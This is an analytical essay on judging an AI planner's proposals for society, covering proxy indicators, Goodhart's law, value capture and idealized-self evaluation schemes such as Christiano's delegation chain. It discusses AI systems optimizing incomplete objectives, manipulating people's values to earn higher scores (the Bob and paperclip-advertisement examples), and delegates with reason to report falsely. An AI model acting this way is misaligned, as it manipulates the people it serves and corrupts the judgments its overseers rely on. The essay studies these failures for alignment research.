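Suppose four goods make a world better: health, wealth, friendship and self-government. A society has 100 units of effort to divide among them, and the value of each good is the square root of the effort it receives, so the first few units matter most:

value = √health + √wealth + √friendship + √self-government.

An even split puts 25 units into each good and gives a value of 4 × 5 = 20, the highest possible. Suppose reviewers can measure only health and wealth, and ask the planner to maximize the sum of the two.

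| Effort on each measured good | Effort on each unmeasured good | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 41 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 25 | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| 40 | 10 | 12.6 | 19.0 |
| 49 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 50 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

If the society starts from the even split, the score rises from 10 to 14.1 while true value falls from 20 to 14.1, and friendship and self-government disappear. Much of the loss comes from taking the last unit from friendship and the last unit from self-government, which together raises the score by only 0.14 and lowers true value by 1.86.

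A society that starts in the first row has neglected health and wealth, so the score and true value rise together at first. People there would have good reason to trust their indicators until they reached the even split, but they could not tell from the score that they had passed it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, that a measure stops being good when people make it their target.

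A very capable planner might also increase the total number of units. With 200 units, it could put 100 into each measured good and bring true value back to 20. With more than 200, the formula gives a world without friendship or self-government a higher value than the original even split. A reviewer who finds this absurd is objecting to the formula, which allows enough health and wealth to make up for the loss of anything else. More accurate measurements of health and wealth would not settle whether she is right.

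### The theorem and its conditions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how general this pattern is. In its model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, each with a lowest possible level. Her utility rises with every attribute, but resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of them all. A machine receives an objective that includes fewer than *L* of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to better meet that objective as far as resources allow.

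They first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the objective includes. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

Their main theorem concerns how bad the result can be. Pick any level of utility *u*, however low. Maximizing the incomplete objective will eventually push utility down to *u* or below, provided two conditions hold:

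- Nobody can keep changing the world in any one direction forever without either running out of resources or falling below a given level of utility. This must be true for every level. Diminishing returns are one common reason why it would be.
- At least one attribute missing from the objective can fall far enough.

The four-goods example does not meet the second condition because no good can fall below 0, so true value stops falling at 14.1. Self-government may have such a floor, but friendship may not, since it can turn into hatred.

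In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that the theorem doesn't quite explain why indicators fail. It shows that maximizing them would be disastrous if the neglected attributes could fall far enough, but perhaps they can't. In his example, value is happiness plus beauty, and maximizing happiness alone leads to a world with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss for a society that began with 3 units of each, but a small gain for one that began with 2. The first condition is also very demanding, because it excludes any scale of value with a limit to how bad things can get.

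Neth suggests a simpler condition, which he calls Actual Balance. It holds when some good that the indicators leave out is above its minimum today, and every achievable world where that good is at its minimum is worse than today's. Maximizing the indicators will then eventually leave people worse off than they are now, though the argument doesn't show how soon. Reviewers could test one good at a time by asking whether any achievable amount of everything else would make up for losing it completely. With 100 units split evenly, the four goods add up to 20. Without self-government, the other three add up to at most 17.3, so they can't make up for its loss. With 200 units, they could reach 24.5. A planner that doubled what people have could therefore abolish self-government and still leave them better off, if adding square roots is the right way to measure how well off they are.

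Even a small mistake in an objective can matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that if designers mistakenly give a machine a small reward for a state it must pass through on the way to its goal, the machine may do best by staying there. Suppose reaching the goal is worth 100, but the machine must then wait so long before trying again that it averages only about 2 per step. If the intermediate state earns 5 per step, the machine does better by never moving on. Income is mostly a means to other things, so a reviewer who gave it even a modest score of its own might get a plan that accumulated wealth and never spent it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that any margin of error, however small, leaves room for a catastrophic objective, but it adds that the objective in the proof is not a natural one and that many imperfect objectives are not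 catastrophic.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two ways to avoid this problem. If the machine leaves every attribute outside the objective exactly as it was, any gain in a suitably chosen objective is a real gain. The example plan could hardly meet this condition because it changes so much at once. Alternatively, people can keep updating the objective so that it always includes the attributes whose improvement would currently benefit them most for the resources required. For a society in the first row of the table, those are health and wealth, and the machine should stop at the even split. This approach is sure to help only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond.

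### How indicators change their users

The reviewers' own values may also shift towards the wrong target that the planner is pursuing. In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes people with rich, subtle or still-forming values whose surroundings offer them a simplified version, often a number. Value capture happens when they adopt that version unaltered and it comes to dominate their decisions. Two friends of one of his relatives skipped the opera on a European holiday because it would not add enough steps to their fitness trackers. Nguyen doubts that they ever consciously decided that steps mattered more than art.

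He also draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before *US News and World Report* began ranking the schools, applicants often had to think about what they wanted from a legal education, because the schools had different missions. Afterwards, most wanted to attend the "best" school, as defined by the ranking. Schools that kept an unusual mission fell in the ranking and then lost donations and student interest. If reviewers approved plans by a published formula, whoever commissions the plans would probably learn just as quickly to drop goals that the formula doesn't reward.

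Warning people about an indicator's limits may not help much. The United Nations publishes the Human Development Index, which ranks countries by how well they support quality of life. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, whom Nguyen cites, the committee behind it issued a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and focused on moving up the ranking, although doing so brought them no concrete reward.

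Reviewers might not notice the change in themselves. They could keep saying sincerely that they want people to flourish, while checking only lifespan and satisfaction when judging whether a plan achieves that. Nguyen contrasts this with someone who counts steps for a few months, asks herself whether she feels better, and stops counting if she doesn't. Nobody can check the example plan this way in advance. Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes a 2026 interview about his book *The Score*, in which he says the simplified values can come from a technology as well as an institution. A planner that reports its own scores could easily be such a technology.

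Accounting researchers call a similar mistake surrogation. In *Lost in translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) found in two experiments that managers tend to treat a performance measure as though it were the strategy behind it. The tendency was weaker when the managers' pay depended on several measures of the same strategy. Reviewers would face the same temptation if their careers depended on how much the plans they approved raised a single number.

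### What would a satisfaction score of 9 mean?

Reported satisfaction seems less likely than other indicators to leave something out, since people can consider everything they care about before they answer. But they also decide what each rating means, and may change this over time, as the dialysis patients perhaps did.

Health researchers sometimes look for such rescaling by asking patients after treatment to rate how they were before it. A patient who rated her condition a 6 at the time and now rates that same condition a 4 may have changed her scale, or she may be misremembering. Rescaling may also help explain why average reported happiness in the United States has hardly risen since the 1970s, although income per person has more than doubled. Life may have improved while people came to expect more before calling themselves very happy. The economist Richard Easterlin, who drew attention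 to this pattern in 1974, thought instead that people judge their incomes against those of others, who have also grown richer.

Suppose each person scores her life out of ten in proportion to the best life she can imagine, so that a life half as good scores five. Suppose too that an observer could somehow place all lives on one common scale of quality.

| | Quality of her life | Best life she can imagine | Reported score |
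|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 54 | 90 | 6 |
| Better life, same imagination | 81 | 90 | 9 |
| Better life, wider imagination | 81 | 135 | 6 |
| Same life, narrower imagination | 54 | 60 | 9 |

If a person rates her life against the best one she can imagine, she could give it a 9 in year thirty because it is 50% better than it is today, or because it is no better but she can no longer imagine anything more. If a plan improved her life and widened her ambitions equally, her score would not rise.

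Survey researchers try to correct for this by asking everyone to rate the same imaginary person. If one group gives her a 7 and another gives her a 4, they are probably using the scale differently. But suppose she is fifty, with a steady job, two children and a mortgage. People in year thirty might give her a 3 because they are stricter with numbers. Or they might use the scale as people did before, but their values have changed and they are horrified that she is growing old and owes money for her house.

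Even a perfectly matched scale would measure only how well people's lives meet their own standards, and the example plan would have supplied many of those standards. A reviewer should therefore ask the planner both what the score will be and what would change it. If people would still answer 9 after losing all their friends, their satisfaction does not measure anything the reviewer would recognise as a good life.

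### The case for indicators

Ignoring indicators and relying on judgment alone would be a mistake. Using unaided judgment, people misjudged how living in California or being on dialysis affects happiness, and researchers found the errors by asking people to rate their lives and moods. A reviewer who is certain that people would be miserable without elections should have to explain a forecast in which they are cheerful. Indicators are equally useful for checking wishful thinking when a committee strongly favors a plan. They also let the committee compare forty plans by the same criteria, and let outsiders see whether it did. Nguyen himself thinks the convenience of metrics is sometimes worth what people give up for it.

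Indicators are more reliable for rejecting plans than for approving them. If reviewers pick the highest-scoring of a thousand plans, its high score is weak evidence that the plan is good, because the top score would have been high whichever plan had it. But if the forecast shows child deaths doubling, they can reject the plan without a theory of the good life.

### Several indicators, floors and revision

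Adding indicators helps. In the four-goods example, the true value is 10 when one measured good is maximized, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four. The experiments on surrogation also support using several indicators. But as Neth observes, a set of indicators can still omit something that nobody knows how to measure, and whatever it omits can fall to nothing. Some researchers would include a measure of people's power to choose and act. Reviewers also have to settle a weight for each indicator they add, and they already had no agreed weight for self-government.

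Setting floors, or minimum requirements, recovers about four fifths of the loss in the same example. Suppose reviewers still ask for as much health and wealth as possible, but require at least 10 units each for friendship and self-government. The planner then puts 40 into each of the others, and true value is 19.0 instead of 14.1. A floor needs only a rough measure, since reviewers just have to distinguish some self-government from almost none. But the planner will do only the minimum that the wording requires. If every town must have an elected council, for example, the councils may have nothing to decide. Reviewers could keep some floors secret and use them only to check finished plans, but if they keep rejecting plans until one passes, they are selecting for the secret floors too.

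Revising indicators regularly is hard. Neth points out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's version requires people to measure every attribute and how much each one matters to them, and that people who could do this would hardly need indicators. He prefers that people stop when things start getting worse and look for better indicators. That requires only a general sense of whether life is improving, but the harm may be slow to appear, and in a world as strange as the example plan's, people may not agree that it is harm.

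With an accurate forecast, reviewers can revise their indicators before anyone carries out the plan. They could ask for a plan, look for anything it would reduce to almost nothing, add that to their list and ask again. They could do this even if the plan would change the world quickly. But they would still have to recognise a loss when they read about it, and after many rounds they might be choosing plans that merely look good on inspection. If they instead revised the indicators during the thirty years, they would depend on people whom the plan had already changed to notice what was missing.

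## Is later approval enough?

A government could avoid most of this work by letting the people who live under the example plan judge it. It wouldn't have to wait, because the planner can forecast what they will say. If nine in ten people would be glad of the plan in year thirty, reviewers could approve it today without understanding much else about it.

Hindsight evaluation means judging an outcome by what the people living in it say, even if their statements are only predicted. Foresight evaluation means judging the predicted outcome from outside, before it happens. Hindsight has an advantage because the people living in the outcome know what their lives are like. For example, healthy people were badly wrong about life on dialysis, and the patients could have corrected them.

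### The paperclip advertisement

Christiano and colleagues imagine someone watching a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes his time to making them. Even someone who had followed his thinking throughout would have noticed nothing wrong with it. The advertisement passes if judged in hindsight, since he is delighted with how things turned out, but he would have refused to watch it if he had read a forecast of its effects. Choosing among plans by predicted later approval carries the same risk, even if the planner is honest.

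Christiano and colleagues suggest a way to detect the advertisement without understanding how it works. Beforehand, the viewer had no reason to prefer one ten-second advertisement to another. The planner can forecast what he would think after seeing each of many possible advertisements. After nearly all of them, he would consider a life of making paperclips a bad outcome. He would think otherwise only after seeing the one the marketer chose, so reviewers should distrust his judgment in that case.

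But sometimes the unusual version of a person is the one to trust. Suppose people think clearly only in ordinary air, and most other mixtures of gases slowly drive them mad. Most versions of a person would then be mad, and the method would treat madness as the proper result of reflection. Christiano and colleagues would therefore favour conditions like those to which humans are adapted. That preference is sensible in this case, but it would also count against a life as unfamiliar as the example plan's, even if people thought clearly there.

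### How foresight turns into hindsight

We can judge the advertisement beforehand because anyone can see that a life devoted to paperclips is absurd. A reviewer reading about year thirty of the example plan may not be able to tell whether a typical afternoon in a simulated environment is worthwhile or pointless. She can tell that the people there look happy and say they are. If she bases her verdict on that, she is only repeating their opinion, even though she is judging beforehand and from outside.

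The format of the forecast can have the same effect. The reviewer can judge future lives for herself if the planner predicts what people will eat, where they will sleep and whom they will see, but if it predicts the essays they will write about their society, she is reading their judgments. She will still need some summaries, because she couldn't read thirty years of raw detail about millions of people.

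In decoupled evaluation, an outcome is rated by people who don't live in it. For the example plan, these could be today's reviewers or the inhabitants of any alternative future, whose ratings of the plan the planner could forecast. Christiano and colleagues propose this separation because it might be easier for an AI system to make its owners easy to please than to do what they want, such as earning money in a competitive economy. The system gains nothing by changing its owners in this way if other people give the score.

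Decoupling does not help the evaluator understand what she is rating, or protect her from a misleading selection of true facts or from influences on her own values. Christiano and colleagues also note that her preferences may differ from those of everyone in the world she is judging. People from a future with elections and people living under the example plan might each reject the other's future, and both verdicts would be properly decoupled. A delegation chain, in which people choose successors who choose their own successors, is one attempt to find a better-informed judge who is still outside the outcome.

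### The fox and the grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox cannot reach some ripe grapes, so he says they are too green. In *Sour Grapes* (1983, reissued 2016), Jon Elster uses the fox to criticize theories on which a society is just if it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his opinion can hardly justify keeping them from him.

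Elster calls preferences formed in this way adaptive preferences. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that the process is unconscious and relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. A monk who deliberately trains himself to want less is not an example, because he knows what he is giving up.

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, applies the idea to women in societies that deny them opportunities open to men. She defends a list of things that everyone should be able to do or be, including some that many women have not wanted for themselves. She thinks this lack of desire does not settle whether those things belong on the list.

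This way of arguing can easily become disrespectful. A woman who says she is content may have thought about the alternatives more carefully than the visitor who discounts her opinion. We all adjust some of our wants to what is possible, and an adult who no longer minds that he will never be an astronaut is not deceiving himself. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. The fable seems to support this view, since it ends by asking whether the fox did better to dismiss the grapes than to complain.

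Reviewers could make some progress by asking the planner what people would do if they could have what they lack. Suppose the inhabitants in year thirty say they don't miss elections. If someone offered to restore elections without taking anything else away, and most people accepted at once, their contentment was probably resignation. If they declined, sour grapes would be a less likely explanation but still a possible one, because people who have gone decades without voting may have lost interest in it.

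### Scores that the system can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put the problem into mathematical form. Engineers commonly train an AI system to maximize a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and they usually assume the rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a family of rules. Each rule belongs to a possible state of the person's mind, θ, which includes anything that affects how she evaluates things, such as beliefs, preferences and emotions. An action can change both the world and θ. If *R* is the score and *a₁* to *aₙ* are the system's actions, then

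total = *R*(*a₁*, θ) + *R*(*a₂*, θ) + … + *R*(*aₙ*, θ),

and somebody has to decide which θ goes into each term.

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Each showing scores −100 by his original values, but the first turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new values each showing scores 100. Suppose doing nothing always scores 0 and the system acts five times. If Bob's values at each moment count, showing him conspiracy theories every time scores −100 + 4 × 100 = 300, so the system converts him. If only his final values count, the same plan scores 500, and the system again converts him. If only his original values count, the plan scores −500, and the system leaves him alone.

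Carroll and colleagues observe that the same numbers can also describe influence that looks desirable. Suppose Bob begins as a bigot, dislikes his first conversation with the neighbours he despises, and enjoys every later one. His original values no longer seem the obvious choice, and most people would side with the later Bob. Since the numbers haven't changed, the mathematics alone can't determine which values to trust.

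Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards:

| Standard | Whose values count | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Can reward making people easier to please |
| Final | The person's at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Can lock in early mistakes |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have had without the AI system | Gives up on helping her do better than that |
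| Constrained real-time | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | May allow little except inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, with no thought for later steps | Misses delayed harm and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous | All those she could come to have | May allow only inaction |

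Scoring a system by people's initial values doesn't even guarantee that it will leave them as they are. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek most wants to be a poet, although being one would not make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial values encourages him to become one. He does and hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his old ambition still determines its score.

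How far ahead the system plans also matters. A system that ignores the future will choose clickbait, which wins attention today and loses trust later. Planning further ahead can avoid this, but it can also make it worthwhile to change people. Carroll and colleagues prove this under the real-time standard for a simple class of cases in which the change is permanent. In these cases, changing people is optimal over a long enough period if they can be better satisfied on average after the change than they could ever be without it. Suppose that ending people's wish to govern themselves loses 20 points in the first year of the plan and gains one point in each later year. The change produces a net loss of 11 points after ten years but a net gain of 9 after thirty.

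The unambiguous standard avoids this by requiring a policy to be at least as good as inaction according to every set of values the person could come to have. It then narrows down the policies that pass by applying the Pareto criterion that Drexler wants advisers to use. This is safe, but it would have let an eighteenth-century slaveholder veto becoming an abolitionist. It would also block the example plan if the plan were worse than inaction according to even one set of values the person could come to have. Pettigrew's weighted average permits more plans, but as long as later selves have any weight, a plan can still score higher by changing what they like.

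Every standard on the list can either permit unwanted influence or rule out too much. The examples are deliberately simple, so they show that failures are possible but not how common they would be. But Carroll and colleagues assume that everyone's values, and how those values would change, are known exactly, so an accurate planner wouldn't remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another in acceptable ways without any theory of how to treat someone whose values change.

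### Marks of legitimate change

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Reviewers who approved only plans that left everyone's values unchanged would prevent legitimate changes. They need to judge legitimacy by how a change happens, because asking whether the new values are better would again require them to judge whether the outcome is desirable, which they couldn't do.

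A natural sign that a change in someone's values is legitimate is that she chose the process and could have stopped it. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls one such process aspiration, as when somebody who finds classical music dull suspects that she is missing something and keeps listening until she loves it. But a drinker may sign himself into a clinic that won't let him leave for a month, and we don't usually think his recovery is illegitimate, even though he couldn't have stopped the process. Children are a harder case, because they get their first values from people they did not choose, and this would be as true of a child born in year ten of the example plan as of any other child.

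Careful thought is another possible sign that later approval should count. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) suggests that when a person's moral judgments change over time, an AI system should follow the later ones if they reflect well-formed preferences. If the person just stopped considering some of the information, the system might reasonably ignore the change. The paper's general point is that the same change can deserve different treatment depending on its cause. But the paperclip enthusiast had five years to think, and nothing in his reasoning looked wrong.

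Reviewers could require that people's values not rest on false beliefs. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that an AI system should at least not increase the errors in the beliefs from which people form their preferences. This would rule out false propaganda, but it might still allow a planner to turn people against elections by giving them accurate statistics and then hundreds of vivid, true stories about corrupt politicians.

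*Constructive Alignment* also limits how much a system may change people's values. At each step, it measures the gap between their values and those they would have developed under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. One limit caps the gap at any step, and another caps the sum of the gaps. The first is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it caps the distance from the baseline, so a slow change would eventually exceed it too. The paper concedes that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve discrimination, addiction or violence. In those cases, a strict limit would protect values that need to change.

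*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) proposes that safeguards become stricter as a system gains more power over what people want. These safeguards include disclosure, ways to contest the influence, reversibility and independent measures of well-being. Disclosure would help the viewer most if it came before the advertisement. If he learned of the influence five years later, he might keep making paperclips, just as a man may go on loving his home town while knowing that he loves it only because he was born there. Literacy is a counterexample to requiring reversibility, since few people who learn to read could choose to forget how, yet hardly anyone objects to schools for that reason.

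These marks are also easier to apply to one person than to a society. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the work of Carroll and colleagues to populations, where the effects of alignment also depend on social connections, differences between people and changes in their environment. The example plan might let a citizen leave the simulated environments whenever she liked, and so pass the test of being able to stop. But if her friends had all come to prefer life inside, she could not get her old life back by leaving.

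## Can a simulated future or idealized self judge instead?

The people living under the example plan would know it best, but the plan would have shaped their opinions. A reviewer might prefer a judge who understands the plan far better than she does but has never lived under it. That judge could be the reviewer herself after twenty years of studying the forecast. She can't wait that long, but the planner could predict what she would say then.

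An idealized self is a hypothetical version of a person with more information, better reasoning or longer reflection. Philosophers used idealized selves to explain what makes something good for a person, and AI researchers later tried to turn them into instructions for a machine.

### Ideal advisers

People sometimes want things that turn out badly for them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible. People can also fail to want things they would enjoy, such as pineapple if they have never tasted it. On a full-information account of wellbeing, what is good for a person is what she would want if she knew what each option would be like. Sobel traces the idea to John Stuart Mill, who thought the better of two options was the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both.

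Peter Railton, who helped develop the idea, refined it in 1986. He imagined a traveller, Lonnie, who feels ill and craves milk, not realizing that he is dehydrated and that clear fluids would do him more good. Railton asks what a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want, which is not always what the informed Lonnie would want for himself. For example, a man who knew every street in a city wouldn't need a map, but he would want his ignorant self to carry one. Similarly, a reviewer's idealized self might be ready to live in a simulated environment and still advise the actual reviewer against it.

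The philosopher David Enoch doubts that people who base value on desire have any reason to idealize those desires. You change the battery in your watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong. Enoch argues that improving someone's desires likewise makes sense only if there is a separate fact about what is good for her that the improved desires would track. Sobel replies that idealizing is meant to make sure she is responding to the real option and not to a false picture of it. Someone running a careful ice-cream tasting might have people cleanse their palates and vary the order of the flavours, even though nobody's favourite is correct in any further sense.

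This seems a good answer, but it justifies only some of the traits people usually give an idealized self. It explains why she should know what an afternoon in the simulated environments is like, but not obviously why she should also be calmer, kinder or much cleverer than the reviewer she advises.

### From advice to instructions

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should take its goals from people's idealized selves, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. The system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed. In his simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he wants a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so the system should give him box B.

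Yudkowsky used "distance" to mean how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. The distance is tiny in Fred's case because one sentence would persuade him. It would be enormous if a reviewer's idealized self approved the example plan for reasons that would take ten years to teach.

In 2012 Paul Christiano tried to define such a process precisely enough to write it as a computer program, though no real computer could finish running it. The program would place a mathematical model of an actual person in a virtual environment with an immensely powerful computer. The simulated person could think for as long as she liked and create whatever tools or companions she needed. At the end she would write down a utility function, which the AI system would try to maximize.

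Christiano later gave two main reasons for changing this proposal. First, an AI system might be capable enough to gain power in the world but unable to work out anything useful about the result of such a long, abstract computation. Second, the simulated person's situation would be quite unlike any that real people face, so she might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones. He wanted a definition based on easier predictions about people living ordinary lives. Ideally, none of them would realize from their surroundings that they were hypothetical people responsible for choosing humanity's goals.

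### The delegation chain

Christiano and colleagues present the new version in an appendix to their report on the diamond vault. It starts from the fact that a person who can't judge the far future can usually judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours. In its simplest form, the procedure works as follows.

1. The planner considers various actions and predicts what would happen to the person by tomorrow under each. In one version of tomorrow she has eaten, and in another she has missed a meal.
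2. She chooses whichever of the people in these predicted futures she would most trust to decide next. This will usually be a version of herself, but she can choose somebody else, for instance if she is about to die or thinks the other person is wiser.
3. The planner predicts whom that delegate would choose in the same way, then whom the next would choose, and so on for a long time.
4. The planner picks today's action according to how much it predicts the last delegate would like it.

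A reviewer of the example plan might start on Monday by choosing between two possible versions of herself on Tuesday. One has slept well and spent the afternoon learning how the allocation system handles complaints, and the other has slept badly and argued with a colleague. She picks the first as her delegate. That delegate might prefer a Wednesday self who has talked to a doctor about aging. After some years of this, the chain might reach a person who understands the whole plan and has a view about it. This last delegate would judge the plan, while everyone before her would only have to judge one day's change in herself.

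The procedure becomes more complicated when the future is uncertain, because each delegate must choose among probability distributions over successors. Christiano and colleagues also suggest giving the delegates help, such as a debate between two AI systems about whom to trust. They present the proposal only as an illustration of how narrow elicitation might be enough, and don't regard it as precise or necessarily desirable.

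They make four assumptions:

- Keeping people safe and fairly happy is relatively easy, even while an AI system carries out complex plans to gain influence on their behalf.
- People accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for later generations to work out what is good, and meanwhile provide the basics according to present moral views.
- The AI system can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
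- The people in the chain are reasonable and understand their situation at least roughly.

The second assumption shows that the proposal was not designed to produce quick verdicts. Christiano and colleagues hope an AI system can tell that a distant delegate will want to be alive and to have some power over her future, and can keep both possible while real people do the thinking. They don't expect it to predict her opinions in any detail. Reviewers who ask for her verdict on the example plan are asking for much more, though a planner whose forecasts were as accurate as this report assumes could supply it.

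The last delegate may also be reluctant to judge today's decision, since she has her own life to think about. Christiano would prefer to ask each delegate only what she wants for her own future, so that the planner goes back and tries another path only when it can't give people what they ask for. But if a delegate realizes that something went wrong twenty years earlier and says so, the planner will choose a different path and her world will never exist. Like Deborah with her child, she has a strong reason to say that everything turned out well. Christiano acknowledged that he didn't know how to handle this.

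### How errors add up

A chain can also go wrong when every delegate is honest. One of them might trust a successor who has been manipulated, as the viewer of the paperclip advertisement was, or might choose a successor carelessly. If each step is sound with probability *p*, errors are independent and nobody repairs them, the chance that all *n* steps are sound is *pⁿ*. At one step a day, thirty years is about 10,957 steps.

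| Chance that each step is sound | All of 100 steps | All of 1,000 steps | All of 10,957 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | Practically 0 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00002 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 0.99999 | 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A delegate who makes one bad choice in a thousand does very well by human standards, but a succession of such delegates over thirty years would almost certainly make at least one.

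Christiano and colleagues reply that everyone already runs this risk. What people do today affects who they will be when they make the next choice tomorrow, so anyone who hopes to become wiser relies on a similar chain. People can be as cautious about changing themselves with an AI system's help as they were without it. They can also build tools, or hand a decision to a machine if they come to trust it more than themselves. Christiano and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether the process will turn out well, but they think the same uncertainty would exist without AI.

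The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it ignores that people correct their mistakes. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of sending a sound chain astray, and each step after that has a 10% chance of putting it right. Over many steps, the chance that the chain is sound settles at 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. If the chance of repair is only 1%, the long-run chance is one half. In a long chain, later delegates' ability to recognise a mistake therefore matters at least as much as how rarely they make one.

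Whether later delegates can correct an earlier one's mistake depends on the mistake. If a delegate has misread a table, someone who checks the figures will probably correct it. But a delegate who has stopped caring about self-government will tend to choose a successor who doesn't care either, and that successor will see nothing to correct. The errors are then no longer independent, and a chain of ten thousand people may be no safer than its least reliable early member.

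The comparison with ordinary life also fits a chain that real people live through better than one that exists only in a forecast. Over thirty real years, people argue with neighbours who have changed in other ways, and they see how their ideas work in practice. A committee that acts on the predicted last delegate's verdict skips this process and may commit a country to the result within a week. The planner can forecast the arguments too, but the committee then has to decide whose arguments to include.

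### One mind and many lives

Even if the chain stays sound for twenty years, the last delegate has to compare life under the example plan with life outside it. Some philosophers doubt that one mind can do this properly.

David Sobel, who defends idealization against Enoch, raised a difficulty for it himself in 1994. Part of what it is like to grow up in an isolated religious community may be not knowing what else the world has to offer. Someone who remembers several other lives can't have that experience. A person could instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But it isn't clear that she would then weigh them correctly, or that there is a correct way to do so.

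Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A very competitive person may be unable to see what is good about a quiet life, however many facts she learns. A being who could appreciate every possible life might have to be so unlike her that its preferences would have little claim to settle what is good for her.

The example plan raises both problems. A child born in year ten would grow up without elections and might never miss them. The last delegate could read the child's diary regularly and still see it from the perspective of someone who used to vote. If the delegate entered the simulated environments to find out what she was missing, she might come to prefer them, as L. A. Paul's argument about transformative experience suggests. She would then know more about the plan, but she would no longer be the outside judge the reviewers wanted.

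Using several versions of the delegate could reduce this difficulty. One would try the new life while others stayed outside, watched for signs that she was losing her judgment and questioned her when she came back. They could learn from her without trying it themselves if she could give them reasons they recognised. But if she could only tell them to try it, they would be in the same position as the reviewers.

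The objection also leaves some uses for an idealized self. A delegate can notice a serious injustice in a plan without appreciating every possible life, and she may be able to rank some lives while leaving others unranked. But reviewers who consult a delegate because their own preferences are incomplete shouldn't assume that hers will be complete.

### The galaxy and the puppies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who finds the idealizing view attractive, has described what taking it seriously might involve. A fully informed version of him would probably need a much larger mind than any human's, so he gives it a brain the size of a galaxy. This imagined self shows him its favourite world, in which light bounces in complicated patterns between tiny mirror-like machines. It compares the result to happiness and to abstract jazz, but admits that the result probably isn't conscious and that it can't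 explain the appeal to him. In this scenario, Carlsmith can create either that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass, and the galaxy-sized self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a ridiculously serious mistake.

He can't tell whether this being has discovered something precious or has become an alien that merely began as him. His agreeing with it after the same process wouldn't settle the question, because he would also agree with a brainwasher after being brainwashed. The puppies at least have a value he can see. A reviewer would face a similar choice if her predicted last delegate urged her to approve the example plan for reasons she couldn't follow.

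Supporters of the delegation chain can reply that the reviewer reaches the final delegate through small steps, each approved by someone close enough to the next person to understand her. This makes the early steps easier to trust, since most people would trust their own judgment more after a night's sleep and some reading. But each delegate's trust in the next doesn't give the first a reason to trust the last, just as someone can find each small change in a friend natural and still be astonished by the total after twenty years. The reviewer could ask the planner where in the chain she would stop understanding the delegates' reasons, because past that point she can't check their arguments and has to take their word.

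Carlsmith also worries that the result may depend on the order in which the idealized self learns things. A person who meets a partner with unusual interests at the right age may read different philosophers, make different friends and end up with different values. If she had met the same people and read the same books in another order, her values might have turned out differently.

The effect can be large even when the final information is identical. In the earlier comparison, the example plan scored 9 for health and comfort and 2 for self-government, while the present scored 5 on both. The plan scores higher overall if the weight on health and comfort is more than about 0.43. Suppose a delegate starts with a weight of 0.45 and will read two books, one by an author who favors a weight of 0.8 and one by an author who favors 0.1. The first book she reads moves her halfway to its author's view.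 She is more settled by the time she reads the second, so it moves her only a quarter of the way.

| Order of reading | Weight after the first book | Weight after both | Score of the example plan | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health, then self-government | 0.625 | 0.49 | 5.5 | Plan beats the present |
| Self-government, then health | 0.275 | 0.41 | 4.8 | Present beats the plan |

Both delegates have read both books, so the instruction to "be fully informed" doesn't say which of them to follow.

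### Who chooses the procedure?

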